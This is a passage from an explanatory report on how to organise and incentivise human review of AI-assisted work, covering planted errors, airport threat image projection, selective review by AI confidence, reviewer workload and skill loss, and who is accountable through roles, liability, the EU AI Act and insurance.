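Disputes have occurred, though nobody seems to have counted them. In a copy of the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer complained that at least half of the resolutions were false, which would raise the price of each real one from 2 dollars to 4 or more. Another wrote in May 2024 that an unchanged bot now showed about 1,300 resolutions a month against an allowance of 210, and expected to pay over 10,000 dollars a year for something the subscription used to include. People with complaints are the most likely to post, so the thread can't show how common false resolutions were. Zendesk later said in the official version of the thread that a team was considering a new definition and an AI check for automatic email replies. The stricter rules of May 2026 came after these complaints, which suggests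 that buyers can push a vendor towards a better proxy.

Vendors publish resolution rates by their own definitions, but there appear to be no independent figures on how often customers with a "resolved" conversation contact the company again, by any route, about the same problem. Of the missing figures, this would be the most useful. Salesforce (2026) told investors in its results for the quarter to October 2026 that its platform had delivered 15.2 billion "Agentic Work Units" to date. Each unit is one task performed by an AI agent, such as using a tool, so the figure measures activity.

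A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for a definition of the outcome closer to what it wants. The shop might pay only if the refund reaches the customer's account within 14 days. The vendor would then lose its fee whenever the warehouse made a mistake, and would reasonably ask for a higher price or for access to the warehouse log. Access would be better for the shop, because an AI agent that can read the log might find the kettle.

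## How can review be organised so that checking is worth a reviewer's effort?

An employer can plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them, or send reviewers only the cases where they are likely to improve on the AI's work. Both approaches raise the share of reviewed cases that contain errors, so each check is more likely to find one. Airports have long planted fake weapons in luggage scans, and their records are the best evidence on how well planted errors work. But neither approach will help much if reviewers have thirty seconds for each case or no longer know how to do the work themselves.

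### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which software turns randomly chosen cases into "plants" before they reach the reviewer, by replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one. The employer already knows the right answer to each plant. The reviewer knows how often plants occur but can't tell which cases they are. She earns a bonus, b, only when she corrects a plant.

Suppose a share ρ of cases are plants, and a check costs the reviewer c dollars' worth of effort and catches an error with probability q. Checking then adds ρqb to her expected pay, so it is worth her while if

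b ≥ c/(ρq).

This is the earlier formula for pay per correct output, with the AI's error rate replaced by ρ, the share of cases with planted errors, which the employer can set. If a check costs a dollar and catches every error, and 2% of cases have planted errors, a bonus of 50 dollars for each one caught is enough to make checking worthwhile. The reviewer earns the bonus on one case in fifty, so it costs the employer about a dollar a case, whatever the AI's error rate. Paying per correct output would cost 1,000 dollars a case at an error rate of 0.1%.

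The scheme costs little because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it earns nothing, whereas she would earn nearly the full reward if she were paid for accuracy.

Yin and colleagues also let the reviewer choose how carefully to check. She does best at the level of effort, e, where

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

On the left, μ(b) is the value of the bonus to her, and q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of catching an error. On the right, c′(e) is how burdensome that extra effort is to her. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the condition. In the paper's simplest example, her best effort equals ρ × μ(b), so doubling the planting rate doubles her effort.

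Companies that buy data labels already mix in test questions with known answers and often base pay on the results. This doesn't give reviewers a reason to check if the AI gets the test questions right, because a reviewer who approves everything will also get them right. Such tests measure only accuracy, so the impossibility theorems on paying for accuracy apply to them unless the employer deliberately makes the AI's answers wrong.

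An employer can plant errors in 10% of cases and pay a $10 bonus for each one caught, or plant them in 0.1% and pay $1,000. Either way, the bonuses cost a dollar a case. But at 10%, the reviewer spends a tenth of her time on cases whose answers the employer already knows, and someone has to prepare all the planted errors. At 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 24 cases a day would meet a planted error about once in 42 working days, so her pay would depend heavily on luck.

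Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers labelling real data, including a survey about Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's messages after the 2020 election. They measured the cost of estimating the average answer to a given precision. Their method, which also chooses which cases to label, cost about 80% less than three alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on a set of protein data. It still did better when the simulated reviewers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

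The simulated reviewers chose their effort by the formula above, so these results show only that the statistics work if people behave as the theory assumes. People may not behave that way, since in Holstein and colleagues' experiment even a targeted bonus seems to have led some people to copy the AI.

### When reviewers can spot the plants

If a reviewer can recognise planted cases before checking them, she can check those and approve everything else unread. Partial recognition weakens her incentive to check the rest but doesn't remove it. Suppose she thinks a case that looks ordinary has a 0.5% chance of being planted. The 50-dollar bonus is then worth 25 cents to her on that case, and the employer would have to raise it to 200 dollars to justify a check that costs her one dollar.

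Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make convincing planted errors. The employer can alter the AI's answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors the AI would never make. When the employer alters a figure, a small change may fall within the range a careful reviewer would reasonably accept, while a large one is obvious. The employer can also reuse past AI errors that someone corrected. These look natural because they are real, but they include only errors that somebody caught, and they may come from an older AI model with different weaknesses.

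A planted error also has to be one that reviewers can catch only by doing the check the employer wants. The online shop in the earlier example might plant drafts that promise a refund within 15 working days when its policy says ten. A reviewer who knows the policy would catch these without opening the warehouse log. She could earn all her bonuses and still tell the woman with the kettle to wait for a refund that isn't coming.

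The software must hold back every planted reply, whatever the reviewer decides, because sending one would deliberately mislead a customer. A reviewer must then check the genuine draft for that customer. At a planting rate of 2%, this adds 20 reviews per thousand cases. The shop could use copies of closed cases instead, so that no customer is waiting, but a reviewer who opened the order would see that the shop had refunded it months ago.

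### Fake weapons in hand luggage

Airport security screeners have a similar job to people who review very reliable AI, because almost every bag is harmless. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few fakes must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise them based on their scores.

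Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these fakes with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security and screeners found the item 79% of the time. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of finding a real item, which would raise the chance from 79% to about 85%. Scores on the fakes therefore reflect a real skill but overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of fakes than of real items.

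It also takes many fakes to separate good screeners from poor ones by their scores. With about 100 fakes per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences, which took 214 fakes on average. In the last six months of the study it took 324, because the average score had risen and many screeners were close to the maximum. It is unclear from the data whether they had become better at the job or just more familiar with the same fakes.

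A reviewer of AI work who checks 24 cases a day, 2% of them containing a planted error, would take almost two years to see 214 planted errors. The employer should therefore be slow to rank her against colleagues, although a bonus could motivate her from the first day. The employer can recognise extreme differences between reviewers sooner. In about 42 days, a reviewer would see 20 planted errors, and would miss ten if she catches half of all errors or two if she catches nine in ten. The same comparison took 167 days when it relied on the AI's natural errors.

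In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the fake threat images used in airport X-ray screening and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, which is an implausible way to smuggle one. Screeners might therefore learn to look for signs that an image is fake instead of looking for weapons.

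The damage seems to be small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners. Weapons at an unnatural angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimate that, without the badly angled weapons, screeners at that airport would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%. Errors planted in text may be easier or harder to recognise than fake weapons, since a false date shows no visible sign of having been planted but an uncharacteristic turn of phrase might give the error away.

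If the only threats an airport screener ever finds are fakes, she may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once she learns that it doesn't contain a fake. In the same way, a reviewer who reports a real AI error and hears that it wasn't planted might conclude that she was mistaken. Partly for this reason, Buser and colleagues think airports also need covert tests, and that lesson applies to AI review too.

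The airport scores also count only the fakes that screeners catch, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%, though the long queues would soon reveal what she was doing. But someone reviewing AI drafts for 50 dollars per planted error caught could flag every draft and earn an average of a dollar a case without checking anything. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying only for the right answer. An employer whose reviewers only accept or reject drafts would have to count false alarms against them.

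It is less clear whether fake threats make screeners better at finding real ones. Research has repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a good reason to expect some benefit. But these studies didn't compare screening with and without fakes, so they support using planted errors to measure reviewers more strongly than using them to improve reviewers' work.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

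Planted errors give a reviewer a reason to check everything, whereas selective review lets her skip the cases where checking is unlikely to help. Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to identify those cases in a 2024 fact-checking experiment that used GPT-4o, then a leading AI model.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further $20. The researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely were true.

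People were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%), but not on the same statements. When the AI's estimate was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% if they had followed it. When the estimate was 81%, they were right only about 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was 50%.

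For each estimate the AI gives, the method compares how often people are right after seeing the estimate with how often the AI would be right alone. It then assigns the decision to whichever is right more often. In this experiment, the AI should decide alone when its estimate is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest. A second stage with new participants tested this policy against several others.

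| Who decided | Did people see the AI's estimate? | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 73.3% | None |
| People, every statement | No | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, every statement | Yes | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last policy beat full human review by 2.6 percentage points and took less than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that the drop in effort did only modest harm to accuracy, so the gain didn't come mainly from saving people's attention for the hard cases. The larger problem was that people trusted their own research too much and overruled the AI when it was right. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Professionals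 may differ, since an earlier study of radiologists found that they mostly undervalued the AI.

Selective review also makes careful checking cheaper to reward, and it removes most of the incentive problem because reviewers no longer see the cases that cause it. Among the cases sent to people, the AI may be wrong 43% of the time, as it is when its estimate is 57%. At that error rate, the reward for accuracy has to be about $2.33 for each dollar of checking effort, assuming perfect checks.

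But the cases where the AI is confident still contain errors, which nobody sees. An AI that rejects every statement it rates 30% likely to be true will wrongly reject about three in ten of them. That may be acceptable for trivia, but not for an insurer refusing claims, where a wrong refusal does far more harm than a wrong payment. The method can allow for such differences if the firm states them. The firm also needs people to check a random sample of the confident cases, because otherwise it won't notice if the AI's confidence stops matching its accuracy. Errors in that sample will be rare, so planted errors would be most useful there.

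Human review adds less as AI becomes more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated its effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still send 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, but would produce only about four more correct answers. This prediction assumes people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The true gain is also hard to measure because the answer key contains mistakes. When the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous key.

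Sorting by confidence works only if the AI is more often right when it is more confident. Bastani and Cachon advise building AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, which would let reviewers sort by task instead. The shop could let its AI answer questions about opening hours and delivery areas unsupervised, and have a person read every reply about a missing refund.

### How many cases, and how fast

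European rules require airport screeners to take a break or switch tasks after 20 minutes at the X-ray screen. The 20-minute limit seems to come from older research on simpler watching tasks. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested it in a 60-minute simulation and found that screeners who worked without a break did no worse than those who rested for ten minutes after every 20.

The same research group then ran a four-month trial at an airport, reported in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). In the trial, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20. Among those with longer sessions, the share of fake threats they caught held steady over time when they viewed bags at a low or average rate, and fell only when the rate was high, as screeners sped up to save effort. Buser and colleagues also describe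 an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that found the same pattern. Screeners who viewed more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of fakes at first but only 87% after half an hour, so they missed about twice as many.

This suggests that an employer should worry more about how fast cases arrive than about how long a session lasts. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody assigned the screeners to fast or slow periods at random. Workload was also measured by the number of images they screened per minute, which depends on how much they rushed as well as on how fast images arrived.

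The reviewers in the earlier example need 20 minutes to check a case properly, so the obvious limit is 24 cases each per day. A firm with 2,400 cases a day needs 100 reviewers. If it employs 50, it has decided that they will skim, even if its policy requires careful review. The limit also has to hold when a backlog builds up, which is one reason to give a named person the power to slow the work.

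Even with a limit on cases, a reviewer who may go home after her 24th has a reason to skim, because approving them all unread saves her four hours. Paying by the case is worse. At 4 dollars a case with no limit, she can earn 192 dollars a day by approving 48 cases unread, or 96 dollars by checking 24. If 2% of cases contain planted errors, a reviewer who checks 24 a day would meet about one planted error every two days, so the bonus for catching it would have to be 200 dollars just to make up the lost pay. On a flat wage for fixed hours, a 50-dollar bonus is enough.

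### Keeping the skill to check

Even a well-paid reviewer with plenty of time needs to know what a correct answer looks like. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on a 1983 article by psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet must take over in the situations it can't handle.

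Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies but test none of them. The remedies include planted errors, compulsory breaks, regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, an end to output targets, and a ban on reviews by anyone who benefits from an approval. The airport studies tested planted errors and breaks, but on people inspecting X-rays, which is quite different from reading an AI agent's plans. The case for dropping output targets and excluding reviewers with a stake in approval rests mainly on incentive theory and on what happened at the insurers.

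Faster reviewing doesn't always mean that attention is fading. The screeners in the four-month trial sped up during their sessions even when they kept catching as many fakes. Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion to watch for reviewers who take less and less time while approving as much as before could therefore mislead an employer. Missing a planted test item is more direct evidence of inattention. Mitchell and colleagues would respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining, which needs no bonus and may feel less like a trap. They also warn that employers could turn any such monitoring into surveillance.

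Evidence that reviewers lose skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite other people's studies, including brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, and many accounts by programmers who found it hard to stay engaged. This evidence doesn't show how quickly an experienced reviewer loses skill or how much practice would prevent the loss. An employer can still work out how large the loss would have to be to justify having reviewers practise without AI. If a reviewer who catches 90% of errors spends a tenth of her time practising, she reviews 90 cases instead of 100 and catches 81% of the errors in the full 100. The practice is therefore worthwhile if her catch rate would fall below 81% without it, and a smaller drop would justify it if the unaided work is also useful.

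Selective review can provide that practice with little loss of accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. A firm could therefore have reviewers judge uncertain cases themselves and then compare their answers with the AI's. When they disagree with the AI and turn out to be right, the firm also gains a real AI error that it can plant later.

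## Who should answer when an AI-assisted outcome is bad?

The firm that uses the AI should usually pay for the harm, because it chooses the system, employs the reviewers and decides how many cases each one gets. Within the firm, a senior person with the power to change or stop the process should answer for its results. Reviewers should answer for how well they did the checks they had the time and information to do. An insurer or vendor can take on the loss by guaranteeing the result, but this can give the firm less reason to check the work unless the guarantor can tell whether the checks are done.

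| Who answers | What they stand to lose | What they control | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Job, licence, reputation | Attention to each case | Checks harder if there is time, otherwise passes cases on or hopes for the best |
| Named outcome owner | Bonus, career | Staffing, targets, the decision to stop | Invests in review, or becomes defensive |
| Firm | Compensation, fines, customers | All of this, and which AI to buy | Checks as much as its own expected losses justify |
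| Insurer or vendor that guarantees the result | Payouts | Price and conditions, and for a vendor the AI itself | Demands checks it can verify, or refuses the risk |

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can take most of the blame when the system fails, even though she had little control over it. In Elish's analogy, the person protects the technology's reputation the way a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

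One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because another reading wrongly indicated that there was too much water. Two weeks later, a newspaper's front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But a clogged pipe that helped cause the accident had been giving trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

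Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the software had misidentified her, and that the automatic braking Volvo had built into the car was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

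The operators and the driver each bore some blame, and Elish doesn't claim otherwise. She also chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the story became public only after months of inquiries. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and heavily publicised.

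Blaming the reviewer also does little to prevent the next error if she lacks time. Suppose she receives 96 cases in an eight-hour day and can properly check 24. The threat of dismissal may lead her to use her time better, but most of the errors in the other 72 cases will still get through. She may also protect herself by sending every doubtful case to someone else, or quit.

### Rules that only require a human

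Many governments have relied on a human reviewer to make algorithms acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that took this approach, 23 of them laws or bills. He found that most research suggested people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies made it easier to adopt bad algorithms and then blame junior staff for the results.

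Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective.

He also points to a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin ruling. The state's supreme court let judges see a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, in which case it needs to be accurate, and a judge's presence doesn't make it accurate.

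Green somewhat overstates the first flaw. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure produced slightly better results than the AI alone. People can help when an organisation chooses their cases carefully. The second flaw remains even then, because a competent reviewer still can't decide whether the organisation should have bought the system.

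Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The agency could gather some of that evidence by planting errors in test cases and measuring how many its reviewers catch at their normal workload, before any real decision depends on them.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a good test of personal accountability because they have far more control than most reviewers. A lawyer who signs a court filing answers for it and can look up every case it cites. Opposing counsel has a strong incentive to look them up too. If the threat of punishment can keep any reviewer checking, it should keep lawyers checking.

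In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge punished them largely because the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged. The programmer Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) put the total at 129 in May 2025. A year later, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal software. Charlotin was then adding about 150 cases a month, up from just over 30 in May 2025.

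Those figures show that penalties haven't stopped the problem, not whether they have reduced it. Nobody knows how many filings people now prepare with AI. If that number grew more than fivefold between the two periods, the share containing invented cases may have fallen. Charlotin may also be finding a larger share of the cases because more people know about his list. Many of the people on it aren't lawyers, so they have no law licence or clients to lose. Three of its five earliest cases involved people representing themselves.

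The penalties are also often small. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer 1,000 dollars and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of what he had asked for. Suppose checking a filing's citations costs a lawyer 100 dollars in time, one AI-drafted filing in 20 contains an invented case, and courts notice half of those. Skipping the check leads to a penalty one time in 40, so being caught has to cost the lawyer more than 4,000 dollars to make checking worthwhile. A 1,000-dollar fine is too small on its own, though damage to the lawyer's reputation could easily make up the difference.

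But if she believes that only one filing in 1,000 contains an invented case, the penalty has to exceed $200,000. Some lawyers may be that confident in research tools that look up real cases before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found that such tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. Telling lawyers this might achieve more than raising the fine.

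UNC Law Library also describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This adds accountability for process to a system that had mostly punished bad results. A lawyer can still sign the statement without checking, but she can no longer say she didn't know she was supposed to check.

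### What an outcome owner needs

Results can be good evidence about the person who organises the reviewing, even though they are poor evidence about any one reviewer. Suppose a department handles 600,000 AI-drafted decisions a year and the AI gets 0.5% of them, or 3,000, wrong. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors, about 300 get through, and if they catch half, about 1,500 do. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 80. Even if only one in ten missed errors is ever discovered, the department head would face roughly 30 known errors in the first case and 150 in the second.

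Holmstrom's informativeness principle implies that results should count for much more in judging her than in judging a reviewer with 200 cases. She also can't blame a rise in errors on the AI, because it is her job to notice when the AI gets worse.

An outcome owner is a named person who answers for the results of an AI-assisted process and has the power to change or stop it. The head of Australia's employment department, for example, can keep welfare penalties paused until they comply with the law. Someone who needs the sales director's permission to pause a faulty system lacks that power.

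She also needs a budget for review. If her department needs 100 reviewers and the finance department pays for only 50, she will be better paid but still take the blame for errors that someone else chose to let through.

The third requirement is data on what happened after each decision. Complaints aren't enough, because many people never complain. The outcome owner for the online shop's refund replies could match them against the shop's payment records, and an insurer's outcome owner could have doctors re-examine a random sample of refused claims.

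Finally, the owner of AI-assisted decisions has to be paid after the results are known. Suppose she dismisses half of her 100 reviewers, each of whom costs 60,000 dollars a year. The firm immediately starts saving 3 million dollars a year, but the extra errors may take two years to surface. A bonus paid in December would reward her for the saving alone. Banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, and many countries now make them award part of each bonus in shares and spread the payments over time, as *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* explains. A firm could likewise hold back part of the owner's bonus until that year's cases have been audited.

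### Senior managers in British banks

The closest working model of an outcome owner is probably the British Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016. A parliamentary commission had said that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", and had found that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

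The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which regulators must approve the most senior people in a bank or insurer, and each of them has a written statement of her responsibilities. One role, for example, covers internal operations and technology. Each senior manager must take reasonable steps in her own area. A bad result can therefore start an investigation, but the regulator judges the manager on what she did about the risk.

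Regulators applied the regime to a technology failure at the bank TSB. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that carried out the move. He remained responsible for overseeing the work he had outsourced, and the same reasoning would apply to a manager who relies on an AI vendor.

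Evidence on the regime's effects is favourable but weak. About 95% of the firms in the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, as did 94% of the senior managers. The survey's main weakness is that firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules had made them behave better. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that it covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 firms concerned, but this matters less, since 140 well-chosen firms would be enough to measure opinion to within about four percentage points.

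Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports a survey by the banks' trade association, which also found that senior managers had become more cautious but found less evidence of change among other staff. The Prudential Regulation Authority couldn't tell whether the regime had led to more or larger cuts in executives' pay after things went wrong. Hickman's *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023) concluded that the regime suits its purpose in principle but falls short in practice.

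Measuring the regime's effect would require comparing its firms with similar firms outside it. Insurers did not fully join until December 2018 and might have provided that comparison, but a similar scheme already covered their senior staff.

The regime has also had drawbacks. Six months after it began, banks reported less interest in senior jobs and more defensive behaviour, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). The nervousness had eased by 2020. An outcome owner for AI might also be defensive at first, refusing useful systems or documenting every step to protect herself.

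The government and regulators now want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). They changed some rules in April 2026, and further cuts need legislation. The FCA (2026), Britain's financial conduct regulator, explains that the plans include a lighter replacement for the part covering staff below the senior managers.

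Companies outside finance can copy the written responsibilities, but they have no regulator to approve or fine the person who holds them. If a company profits from skipping review, it may appoint someone who doesn't object.

### Where liability works and where it fails

Liability gives the firm itself a reason to review AI-assisted work. In the ten-dollar report example, the firm gains from review only if it bears at least 47% of the damage. A law that made the firm fully compensate everyone harmed would raise its share to 100%, and review would then be more profitable than skipping it.

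Such a law can take two forms, which correspond to outcome and process accountability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to decide how much checking was reasonable. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide this, which is an advantage when nobody can see how closely a reviewer read. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to find better ways of checking that no court has thought to require.

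Both forms work poorly if victims can't trace the harm. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that software suggested it. If only a quarter of victims find out and sue, a firm that compensates them in full bears only a quarter of the damage, and it will drop the review. A court could correct for this by awarding those who sue four times their damage, or 1,600 dollars for a 400-dollar loss, but it would need to know how many victims never came forward.

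Delayed harm has a similar effect. A firm that discounts future costs at 8% a year values a 400-dollar payment due in ten years at about 185 dollars today. That is 46% of the damage, just under the share that makes review worthwhile. Courts can add interest, but the managers who cut the reviewers may have left by then and kept their bonuses.

Some harms cost more than the firm can pay. Suppose a company with 10 million dollars in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an error that would do 100 million dollars of damage, and 50,000 dollars' worth of checking would remove the risk. Checking is worth it for society, since the expected damage is 100,000 dollars a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 10,000 dollars a year, and it saves money by skipping the checks.

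Catalini and colleagues expect these differences to decide which industries pay for expert review. They predict that firms in health care, finance and defence will keep hiring experts to check AI because failures are expensive for those firms. They expect spending on checks to collapse where harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak.

### The European Union's oversight duties

Regulation can require oversight even where no victim is likely to sue. The European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026). A system that answers questions about refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

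The Act divides the duties between the vendor and the firm that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk of the kind the Act covers, and keep its logs for at least six months. The firm must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make a decision about them, which should make some harm easier to trace. Six months may be too short for the logs, though, since a patient in the Cigna case needed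 seven months to establish that the refusal of a single blood test was wrong.

Both articles require a process, but neither sets a maximum error rate or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a firm could comply and still have bad results. The closest they come is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and it too governs method. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

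A process rule has a clear advantage over liability because an authority can fine a firm for lacking trained reviewers before anyone suffers harm. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own resources, and neither article mentions caseloads or pay. A firm could train its reviewers well but pay them 4 dollars a case, which would reward them for approving drafts unread. A strict regulator might argue that a reviewer with no time to read lacks the "necessary support", but the text leaves this unclear.

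None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed above and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

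### Selling a guaranteed result

Catalini and colleagues propose that AI companies, rather than users, could take on the risk of a bad outcome. They expect these companies to stop competing on what their software can do, since rivals will soon match it, and to compete on how much of the risk they can accept. Under this model, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", the customer would buy an insured outcome, and the seller would pay if it wasn't delivered.

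For the online shop, the vendor might pay 50 dollars whenever its AI confirms a refund that does not arrive. A vendor that charges per resolution risks only its fee of about a dollar, so the guarantee would give it a much stronger reason to have the AI check the warehouse log.

Such a seller needs enough capital to pay claims and enough reliable records of past cases to check new ones cheaply. Catalini and colleagues think few companies will have both, and that the best human experts may end up working for a handful of large guarantors. Customers would then have little choice of guarantor and might pay high prices.

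A guarantee also protects only the person who holds it. The Australian government could have bought one from Deloitte, but the jobseekers whose payments stopped would have received nothing from it. Catalini and colleagues accept that the market won't provide this protection on its own. They want governments to impose strict liability, compulsory insurance or audit trails, so that firms have a risk they need to insure. Compulsory insurance would also help when the harm exceeds a firm's assets, because the insurer would have the money to pay.

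### What insurance does to checking

Insurance can also remove the incentive that liability gives a firm to review its reports. Suppose the firm in the ten-dollar example is liable for all the damage, which averages 8 dollars a report without review and 1.60 dollars with it. If an insurer can confirm that the review takes place, it can offer a discount of 6.40 dollars a report, and the firm will keep the review because it costs only 3 dollars. If the insurer can't confirm this, it has to charge the same price either way. The firm is then fully covered and saves 3 dollars a report by dropping the review.

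Insurers usually deal with this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss. Here the firm would have to pay at least $187.50 of every $400 claim to have a reason to keep reviewing. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, that amount would double to $375, and the insurance would cover only the last $25. Better AI therefore makes it harder to insure a firm without weakening its incentive to check. An insurer could avoid the problem by covering only firms that test their reviewers with planted errors and basing the premium on how many the reviewers catch.

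Insurers also worry about many firms making claims at once. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never see 150. But if all the firms use the same AI model and an update makes it fail, thousands could claim in the same week.

That fear helps explain why ordinary business insurance has begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording in general liability policies to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, wrote the wording.

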